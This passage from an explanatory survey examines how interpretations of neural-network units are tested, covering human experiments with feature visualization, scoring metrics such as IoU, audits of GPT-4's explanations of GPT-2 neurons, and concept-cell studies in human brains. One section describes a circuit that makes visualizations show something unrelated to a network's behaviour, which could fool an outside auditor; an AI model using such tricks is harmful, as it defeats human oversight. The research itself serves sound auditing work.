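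The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, who served as experts. Accuracy was about 68% with synthesised images, 66 to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. The experts did only slightly better. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy in which the photograph's main object was more visible. Part of the difficulty came from the task, because the patches had a fixed size and shape and some pairs differed little in activation. But the task was the same with the other kinds of reference image, and synthesised images had no clear advantage over them.

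*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a measure called explanation utility that is helpful here:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Synthesised images raised accuracy above the unaided level by roughly 30 percentage points in the task with two photographs and 8 in the occlusion task (from 60% to 68%). The tasks differ in difficulty, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but they show why accuracy with the images means little unless it is compared with unaided accuracy.

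### Larger models and weaker activations

Larger networks might be easier to interpret unit by unit, since they can spread their features over more units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two photographs on nine image models. The models had from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and their training sets had from about a million images to 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 responses passed their quality checks.

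With photographs as references, people got about 80% right for every model. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and two of the most recent designs did worse. People did better with photographs than with synthesised images for every model on which the researchers tested both. The researchers made no synthesised images for the two transformers because no generally accepted method existed for that design.

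For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the same reference images but used test photographs that activated the unit less extremely, from the 99th percentile of its activation range down to the 85th. Accuracy dropped steeply even at the 99th percentile, where people shown synthesised reference images performed close to chance. Units that had been easy with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy with less extreme ones.

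This is the best evidence that the top images can mislead people about the rest of the range, but it does not show that the labels were wrong. Each ImageNet category makes up about 0.1% of the collection. A unit that responded perfectly to only one category would therefore have a photograph of something else at its 99th percentile, and nobody could pick it out by looking for the category. The researchers argue that the comparison was fair because activations tailed off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images. However, activations for different things can overlap and form a single smooth curve, as those for dogs and lorries could in the example above. To find out, somebody would have to look at the photographs from the middle of the range and say what is in them.

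### Replacing the participants

Testing every unit in a model with human participants is too expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses a separate model, trained to match human judgements, that measures how similar two images look. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a test image q and a set E. For each test image, one calculates how much closer it is to the strong set than to the weak set:

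Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the test image that really does activate the unit strongly and q⁻ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the values of Δ are equal, p is 0.5, which is chance. If the expression inside σ is 2, p is about 0.88. The score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images. The only adjustable number is α, which the researchers set using the human results for 5% of the units.

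Across the units that people had already judged, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82, because each human figure came from about 30 answers and was therefore noisy. The researchers also used the score to make predictions about untested units. In two models, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

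Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. When the researchers trained a model from scratch, its average score rose sharply during the first pass through the data and then declined. They suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for things like colours and later replace them with more complicated ones. A first comparison found no systematic difference between sparse autoencoder features and the original units.

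The score measures only whether the images that strongly activate a unit look alike, without reference to any concept, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the noise allows. Participants may therefore have been matching pictures by appearance, without forming any idea of what the unit responds to. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The unit that fires strongly on dogs and half as strongly on lorries would also get a high score. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page, the group is now adapting the score for use during training, to make networks more interpretable. A network trained this way might end up with units whose strongest images look alike, while the images that moderately activate them are as mixed as before.

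### Building a network with misleading visualizations

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualizations were unrelated to their behaviour on photographs. This was possible because a network can process synthesised images differently from photographs.

They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. This is an easy distinction, since feature visualization begins with noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. In effect, they then wired up three more units, where k is a large constant:

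B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = ReLU(B + C)

For a photograph, E is 1, so the large negative term silences B, and A equals F. Unit A then responds to feathers but not to doughnuts. During feature visualization, E is 0, which silences C, so A equals D and the resulting image shows a doughnut. The researchers applied this circuit to the entire last layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the units' visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*.

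A different method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that synthesised images usually cause much higher activations than any photograph. The researchers added components that stay at zero when activations are in the normal range and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer of another network then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change. A company could use such tricks to deceive an outside auditor who relied on feature visualisation.

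Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known category. They synthesised an image for the "cat" unit and compared the activations it caused in all the earlier layers with those caused by real cat photographs. Through about the first two thirds of the network, these activations were hardly more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of unrelated categories were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

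They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a bit too strong for a test of one network's output units. The early layers might also process a pencil drawing of a cat differently from cat photographs, and we could still learn something true about a cat unit from the drawing. But the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where the network should process a good picture of a cat much as it does a photograph of one.

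### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when feature visualization is guaranteed to work. They assumed a perfect version that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and reports both values, then asked whether someone with this information could predict the activation for another input.

The units a = x and a = x¹⁰⁰, each with a single input x between 0 and 1, both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.9, their activations are 0.9 and about 0.00003. If we knew that a unit with one input was linear, we could calculate its activation at every x from the two endpoints, but with two inputs, knowing the unit is linear isn't enough. The units a = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and a = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) their activations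 are 0.5 and 0.9.

The theorems generalise this. Someone who always guesses that a unit's activation is halfway between its minimum and maximum will never be off by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualization can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with the same visualization and very different behaviour between the two extremes. Such a method also cannot guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Of the function types the paper examines, only constant functions and straight lines with one input let someone reliably predict the activation itself. One other type, functions known to change very slowly, allows a reliable answer to the easier question.

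These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that visualizations of trained networks are usually wrong. The 82% accuracy in the first human experiment suggests that visualizations often contain real information. The same reasoning applies to top photographs, which are also points near a maximum.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploratory work. Like Leavitt and Morcos, they would use a striking image to suggest a hypothesis but not to confirm it. They suggest always combining feature visualization with other methods, including dataset examples. The experiments with people also suggest starting with the photographs when a suitable dataset is available.

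### Generating more natural images

Recent work tries to keep synthesised images closer to photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies several of the new methods. VITAL (2025) still optimises an image under regularisation. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, also from 2025, search for text prompts that make a diffusion model, a type of image generator, produce suitable images. Zhou and colleagues object that searching for prompts loses anything the prompt cannot express.

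Their own method uses the activation to guide the diffusion model directly, and it produces a sample of images instead of looking for a single best one. If p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) is the activation, the method aims to draw images with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βs(x))

At β = 0 this gives ordinary images. Raising β to 1 multiplies the probability of an image with an activation of 3, relative to one with an activation of 0, by about 20. Of all the ways to reach a given average activation, this one departs least from the distribution of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ. Keeping only images above a cut-off departs further. Many of the images it keeps barely pass, so a small change in the cut-off can replace much of the sample. Zhou and colleagues confirmed these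 predictions in a two-dimensional toy model, then applied the method to DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons.

Raising β gradually would let a researcher see how the images change as the average activation increases, which neither a top-nine list nor a single synthesised image can show. But images that stay close to natural ones keep the correlations between objects. If most leashes in photographs are attached to dogs, the images generated for a unit that responds only to leashes will mostly show dogs.

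## How is the match between a description and a unit's activity scored?

The earlier unit, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, has a purity of only about 15% when one photograph in a hundred shows a dog. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, it fires on 90 of the 100 with a dog and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of the 585 photographs it fires on show a dog.

Other scores differ just as widely. Accuracy, the share of photographs on which the label and the unit agree, is 95%, because the unit stays silent on 9,405 photographs without a dog. A unit that never fired would do even better, at 99%. Intersection over union (IoU) ignores the photographs that have neither a dog nor any firing. It divides the number of photographs that have both by the number that have at least one:

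IoU = 90 / (90 + 495 + 10) ≈ 0.15

IoU depends only on hit rate and purity, through the formula

1/IoU = 1/(hit rate) + 1/purity − 1

so it can never exceed the lower of the two. Here the low purity keeps it down.

### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, the method behind the rotation experiment on AlexNet described earlier, was published by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues in 2017. It uses IoU to label the units of image networks, counting pixels instead of photographs. For each photograph, a cut-off turns the unit's grid of activations into a map of the pixels where the unit is active, and human annotations provide a second map of the pixels that belong to a concept. The method computes the IoU of the two maps across the collection, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the result is above 0.04.

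This threshold is low. By the formula above, a unit with equal hit rate and purity would pass with less than 8% on each. Some leniency is reasonable when counting pixels. A unit that fired on the head of every dog and on nothing else would have an IoU of only 0.2 if heads made up a fifth of the annotated dog pixels. But a unit can also score 0.2 because it misses most dogs or fires on many other things, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

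### "Object detectors" that miss objects

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several selectivity measures on the same units. They ran AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers.

One measure was purity among the 60 photographs that activate a unit most. An earlier study had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 showed the same kind of object. One AlexNet unit meets this threshold, with monarch butterflies in 59 of the 60. However, the collection contains 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so the 59 are about 5% of them, and another 72 do not activate the unit at all.

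Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs, but also more photographs of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximises informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This unit reached 0.82 out of a possible 1, yet roughly 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something other than a monarch. They call this 99% a false-alarm rate, but it is one minus purity. The actual false-alarm rate is the share of non-monarch photographs that are above the threshold, and it can be at most 18%, because the hit rate cannot exceed 100% and informedness is 0.82. Purity is so low because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. The same unit can therefore have a purity of 98% or about 1%, depending on the threshold.

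Another measure compares the average activation for a class, μ₁, with the average for everything else, μ₂:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9, but the score uses averages, which can hide how a unit responds to individual photographs. A unit that responds to only one photograph, of a butterfly, scores 1. If a unit has an activation of 0.9 for every butterfly and 0.8 for everything else, a threshold between those values separates butterflies perfectly, but the unit scores only 0.06. One real unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the photographs that activated it most strongly were most often of orangutans.

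No unit separated a class completely from the rest. The best of them ranked 8% of monarch photographs above every photograph of anything else.

Gale and colleagues then tested units that Network Dissection had labeled as bus detectors in two other networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The test collection contained 300 buses among 100,000 photographs. One VGG-16 unit, whose IoU of 0.15 was among the highest, had a non-zero activation for 99% of the buses, but also for 49% of the other photographs. Among the 100 photographs that activated it most, 53 showed buses. The highest count for any bus unit was 58, and several GoogLeNet units had no buses in their top 100.

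Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The evidence supports this if a detector must be right most of the time when it fires and must also find most of the objects. They acknowledge that where to draw the line is a matter of terminology. A unit with 58 buses in its top 100 still does almost 200 times better than chance, so the label is informative. They also judged the AlexNet units only against ImageNet's own classes, which can be as narrow as a single breed of dog. A unit that fired on the face of any dog would have low purity for each breed, and a unit for orange and black wings would fail as a monarch butterfly detector even if "orange and black wings" described it perfectly.

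### Two lists and a metric

By 2025, so many measures were in use that it was hard to compare results between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all of them fit a common framework. The researcher runs a collection of inputs through the network and records the unit's activation for each one in an activation vector. A concept vector records whether the concept in the description is present in each input, or how probable it is. The concept values can come from an annotated dataset, human raters or another model. The researcher then uses a metric to compute a single score from the two vectors.

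Researchers often ask people whether a label fits a unit's top images, but this measures only purity, and only near the top of the activation range. In the earlier example of six animal pictures, "pet" and "animal" had the same purity. The right label, "pet", has the highest IoU at 1, followed by "dog" at 0.67, "animal" at 0.5 and "cat" at 0.33.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests of the metrics. Both start with a label that fits a unit well. In the Missing Labels Test, they delete each positive entry in the concept vector with probability one half, so that the label becomes too specific. In the Extra Labels Test, they mark randomly chosen inputs as containing the concept until there are about twice as many positive entries, so that the label becomes too general. A good metric should give the altered label a lower score in both tests.

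We can work out what happens with an ideal unit that fires on 10 photographs out of 10,000, where those 10 are the only ones that show the concept:

| Metric | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Purity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
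| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

AUC is the probability that an input on which the unit fires has a higher concept value than an input on which it doesn't, with ties counting as half. F1 is the harmonic mean of hit rate and purity. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists, and correlation does the same after subtracting the average from each list. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots hit rate against purity as the researcher lowers the concept value required to count as a positive.

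Accuracy barely changes in either test because nearly all of the 10,000 photographs have neither the concept nor any firing, and the unit and the label still agree on those. AUC also barely changes when extra labels are added, because only 10 of the 9,990 silent photographs are wrongly labeled, even though half of all the labels are then wrong. For a unit that fires on a tenth of the photographs, making half of the labels wrong in this way would lower AUC by about 0.06. Oikarinen and colleagues found that rare concepts explain most of the failures.

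One study tested 18 metrics on units from vision and language models, and on idealised units that fire at various frequencies. A metric passed if missing labels and extra labels each lowered its score by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units, in every version of the tests. On the real units, extra labels never lowered purity, and missing labels lowered the hit rate for only 46% of units. Only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed, and two other metrics gave inconclusive results.

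The researchers describe passing these tests as a minimum requirement. IoU passes, but some units that met the 0.04 cut-off as bus detectors had no buses among their top 100 photographs. The tests show that IoU falls when a label gets worse, but they do not show how high it should be before we accept the label.

In a further experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known meanings, mainly from output layers, where each unit stands for a category. They scored every unit against every candidate label and checked whether the right pairs got the highest scores. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of a perfect 1, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Purity scored only 0.67. But the hit rate scored 0.80, almost the same as IoU, despite failing the Missing Labels Test. A metric that fails that test can therefore still be useful for choosing from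 a list of labels, at least for units trained to stand for one category. Correlation also has a practical advantage over cosine similarity, since adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the cosine but not the correlation.

The ranking matters for polysemantic units. If a unit fires on dogs and lorries, the label "dog" is too specific. Purity reveals this problem, but the hit rate doesn't, because every dog still activates the unit. A description with several parts might fix it.

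### Scoring explanations of language-model neurons

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A model then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation for each token in new passages. The score was the correlation between these simulated activations and the real ones. This method is often called explain-simulate-score.

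Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 explanations chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 top-scoring ones (those with scores of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total). In what they call the observational mode, they checked whether each neuron fires on the described concept and whether it fires on anything else.

To estimate the hit rate, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted an explanation and put each into a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron fired on those words or phrases. To estimate purity, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the explanation. They checked the results by hand and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases.

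On average, the neurons responded to only 64% of the words that their explanations picked out (the hit rate), and only 50% of what activated them was related to the explanation (the purity). The mean F1 was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's explanations matched their own neurons better than chance.

Some of the errors were systematic. One neuron, which GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" in the middle of a sentence but not on "Thursday" at the start of another. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", which suggests that the preposition mattered more than the day. Another neuron, which supposedly responded to small or minor changes, was about equally active for "drastic", "major" and "enormous". In most cases, though, the other words that activated a neuron had no clear connection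 to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own.

How could these explanations have had simulation scores of 0.8 or more? The score used only ten passages per neuron, five that contained top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction q of all passages contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random passages contains it is

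1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", this happens in about 0.5% of cases. In the other 99.5%, the error doesn't affect the score, even though the neuron ignores half of what the explanation covers. The tests of metrics point to the same weakness. Ordinary correlation passed both tests, but when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled half of the inputs from the top activations, extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of units.

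Two choices in the audit limit what can be concluded from its poor results. First, Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so the explanations may account for most of the strong firing even if they miss half of all firing. Second, they measured the correlation between simulation score and F1, which was −0.1, only for explanations that scored between 0.8 and 1. It is therefore weak evidence about whether explanations that score 0.8 are better than those that score 0.2.

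The wording of the explanations is part of the problem. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" should include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". Someone has to decide what such an explanation covers before its hit rate or purity can be measured, and a broader reading raises purity but lowers the hit rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

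### Swapping activations

Huang and colleagues also used an intervention mode to test whether the model used the neurons as the explanations implied. For example, GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the information about the year, replacing its activation with the one recorded while the model reads "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

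The researchers designed two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. Together, these concepts covered 27% of all explanations. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by the scores of their GPT-4 explanations, swapped the activations of the top 1%, the top 6% and so on, and counted how often the model's answer changed as predicted. For comparison, they repeated this with random neurons and with neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test sentences.

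On most tasks, neurons chosen on the basis of their explanations did no better than random ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers did somewhat better, but still far worse than the neurons that tracked the concept. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked a concept best accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping all the neurons in that layer. The researchers did not find any task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

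This result counts against using these explanations to edit the model. It is weaker evidence against the explanations themselves, which describe the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects. The neurons that tracked the concept also had an advantage, because the researchers had selected them using the test sentences.

### How many images does a score need?

All of these scores are estimates from a finite set of inputs, and researchers usually pick the best of hundreds or thousands of labels, so a label may score highest by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted results from learning theory to work out how large the errors can be. They observe that labeling a unit reverses the usual machine learning problem, since it involves searching for a label that matches a given part of the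 network rather than a network that matches given labels.

If there are C candidate labels and m is the number of inputs that a score is based on, then with probability at least 1 − δ no score is off by more than

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2m )

and the true score of the chosen label is within 2r of the best available. What differs between the metrics is m. Take the dog unit from the start of this section, with 1,000 candidate labels and δ = 0.05. Accuracy uses all 10,000 photographs, so r is about 0.02. Purity uses only the 585 photographs on which the unit fired, which gives r ≈ 0.10, and IoU is about the same. The hit rate depends on just 100 dog photographs, and r rises to 0.23. If only 10 photographs showed a dog, r would be 0.73, and the guarantee would be almost worthless.

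Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In one, the concept appeared in one input in a thousand, and the unit had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so purity was only 1.8%. Estimates of the hit rate and AUC had much larger errors than estimates of purity and IoU. (They call the hit rate "recall" and purity "precision", the reverse of their earlier usage.) Accuracy had the smallest errors, but it failed both tests for bad labels. Many photographs neither show the concept nor make the unit fire, which makes accuracy both easy to estimate and insensitive to mistakes. Even a precise estimate of accuracy therefore can't replace a rough estimate of IoU.

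They also propose measuring how stable a label is. The researcher draws 100 random collections of photographs from the original collection, with repeats allowed, and redoes the labeling on each. If "dog" wins 60 times and "wolf" 35, the method reports both, because "dog" alone would hide the uncertainty. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses a model trained on images and captions. CLIP-Dissect also produced abstract labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

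The set has a guaranteed probability of containing the right label, but only under certain assumptions. The right label must be among the candidates and score higher than every other candidate by a fixed margin, which is unlikely for a unit that responds equally to dogs and lorries. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse the same photographs. If the original collection contains no lorries, resampling it cannot reveal that the unit responds to them.

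### Could the match be due to chance?

When thousands of units are compared with many concepts, some pairs will match well by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) shows how strong a match has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as one's grandmother.

They measure the association between a unit and a concept by mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They then find the fraction of all units whose association with the concept is at least as strong. The negative logarithm of this fraction is the unit's surprisal for the concept, and a unit's selectivity is the share of its total surprisal, added up over all the concepts tested, that belongs to one concept. If no unit has a preference for any concept, then with C concepts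 the probability of a selectivity of s or more is

P = (1 − s)^(C−1)

With 20 concepts, a selectivity of 0.3 would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. A search through 2,000 units and 20 concepts involves 40,000 pairs, so chance alone would produce dozens of such results. Knauer and Rodner correct for this by multiplying the probability by twice the number of pairs.

They tested TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, on four tasks with records from hospital emergency departments, using diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each task they picked the pair of unit and code with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. Two of the four pairs were significant, one for congenital malformations (selectivity 0.73) and one for transport accidents (0.62). The other two, with selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30, were not.

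The significance comes entirely from selectivity, because surprisal can never be significant after the correction. With N units, the smallest possible fraction in the surprisal calculation is 1/N. The correction multiplies this by 2NC, which gives 2C, and 2C is always greater than 1. The formula also assumes that a unit's associations with different concepts are independent, which is doubtful for medical diagnoses that often occur together. Knauer and Rodner mention both problems.

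Even a very small p-value shows only that the unit has some preference, which is a much weaker claim than its label implies. A selectivity of 0.73 means that malformations account for 73% of the total surprisal across the tested concepts, not 73% of the unit's firing. This share would probably fall if the researchers tested more concepts, because the total surprisal would grow.

### Generating images to check a label

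A label can also be tested on generated images. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, first choose units with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation many times the median. They take the 20 photographs that activate a unit most, crop them to the active region, group similar-looking crops, and use an image-and-text model to suggest labels for each group. An image generator then makes new pictures from each label. The score, called the activation rate, is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

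For one unit in ResNet-18, the top photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When the researchers tested each label with generated pictures, the activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so they rejected the first label. This improves on accepting whatever the top photographs suggest, because either label could have failed the test.

For ResNet-50, the researchers report an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. But they first take the mean over all labels, then discard every label below that mean and average the rest, which is bound to raise the figure. Without the verification step, their average was 73%. This is a fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%, although the method had still chosen which units to label.

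The activation rate is a hit rate, and it can be high even when purity is very low. By definition, each unit fires on 1% of the ordinary photographs. If curly coats appear in 0.1% of those photographs, they can account for at most a tenth of the unit's activations, even if every photograph of a curly coat activates it.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why purity is hard to measure with generated images. Researchers know that the generated images show the concept, but they usually treat all the ordinary photographs as if they did not, although some do. The concept vector is therefore missing labels. Metrics whose scores fall when labels are missing are unsuitable, so researchers tend to choose others, which favour descriptions that are too specific. For example, if a unit responds to any curly coat, pictures of "a brown poodle with a curly coat" will activate it as reliably as pictures of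 "a curly coat".

They suggest measuring the two quantities separately. Generated pictures can provide the hit rate, and people or a model can estimate purity by judging what is in a sample of the ordinary photographs that activate the unit. The researcher can then combine the two results into an F1 score. Huang and colleagues had already done much the same with text. For image units, estimating purity takes little extra work, because a random sample of a few hundred of these photographs would be enough to distinguish a purity of 10% from one of 90%.

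## Does an interpretation survive new stimuli and new contexts?

Every score depends on the inputs used to compute it, and those inputs may contain coincidences that no score would reveal. Suppose every tank in a set of photographs stands under a blue sky and nothing else does. A unit for tanks and a unit for blue skies then fire on the same photographs, and both labels get perfect scores for both units. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) mention a case like this in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* and conclude that telling the two units apart takes careful thought about which data make a reasonable test.

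### Breaking the links

An invariance check supplies the photographs that are missing. The researcher lists the properties that usually accompany the claimed concept, then finds or makes stimuli in which each property and the concept come apart. If the interpretation is right, the unit's tuning should be the same in all of them. For a dog unit, the list might include lawns, leashes, fur and a position near the centre of the picture. Checking for lawns takes four kinds of image:

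| What drives the unit | Dog on a lawn | Dog on a sofa | Empty lawn | Empty sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| Lawns | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| Only dogs on lawns | fires | silent | silent | silent |

If an ordinary collection consists mostly of dogs on lawns and scenes with neither, all three units look the same.

If a unit fires on empty lawns and ignores dogs on sofas, the label "dog" is wrong. If it fires only when a dog is on a lawn, the label is right about the dog but too broad. The label is also too broad if the unit fires on photographs of dogs in every setting but not on pencil drawings of them. Narrowing the label is reasonable in these cases, but a researcher could save almost any label by adding exceptions ("dogs, except in drawings, at night or from behind"). The narrower label is a new hypothesis, so the researcher needs to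 test it on new images.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In the best-known invariance check, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers used the pictures that made a cell respond to propose a label for it. They then tested the label in a second session with three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, varying the clothing, size and viewpoint.

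One cell in a patient's hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The patient saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed Aniston alone. The cell fired about five times on average in response to these seven and was nearly silent otherwise. The AUC was 1.00, meaning that each of the seven drew a stronger response than any of the other 80.

The 80 others included pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which did not activate the cell. The perfect score therefore applies to the label "Jennifer Aniston alone", and the label "Jennifer Aniston" is too broad. It may also be too narrow, because the cell responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, without Aniston, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Such overlap seems typical. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal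 associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) found that when cells in this part of the brain respond to more than one person or place, the patient usually associates them with each other.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units, each either a single cell or a few neighbouring cells whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 passed the invariance test. To pass, a unit needed a higher AUC for its preferred person or thing than for any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people, or to a person and an object.

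All pictures of one person share some visual features, so the researchers also showed written names. A cell in another patient responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the words "Halle Berry". It didn't respond to pictures of someone else in the Catwoman costume. Facial features could not explain the response to the written name. Only 8 of the 132 responsive units showed this strongest form of invariance, reacting to both a person and that person's name.

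Another recording shows how easily a researcher can choose the wrong concept. A unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Scoring the unit against the buildings' correct names would have counted its responses to the temple as false alarms, even though they matched what the patient believed.

*Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* reports the reverse check, in which the perception changes while the picture stays the same. The researchers blended the faces of two people the patient knew and biased which person the patient would see. The cells' firing closely followed which person the patient recognised.

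A recent proposal is that some of these cells respond to visual features that several faces share, rather than to identity. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* objects that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and counted a response when firing rose two standard deviations above its usual level. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had shown each picture six times and required a rise of five standard deviations.

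### The same person in two stories

A cell that responds to pictures of Aniston might behave differently when she appears in a story. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine patients in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. For each patient, they wrote four short stories, two about each of two people (or, in a few cases, places) that had activated a cell. In one story, the patient visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into Jackie Chan. The other story about Chan has a different time, place and event.

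Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two identities while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about the same identity. Using all the recorded activity, the researchers identified the person or place a patient was seeing 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for each.

A statistical test may find no difference because there is too little data. Rey and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference large enough to matter. In at least 95% of the cases without a significant difference, the responses to the two stories were equivalent. This is much better evidence of invariance than a non-significant result alone.

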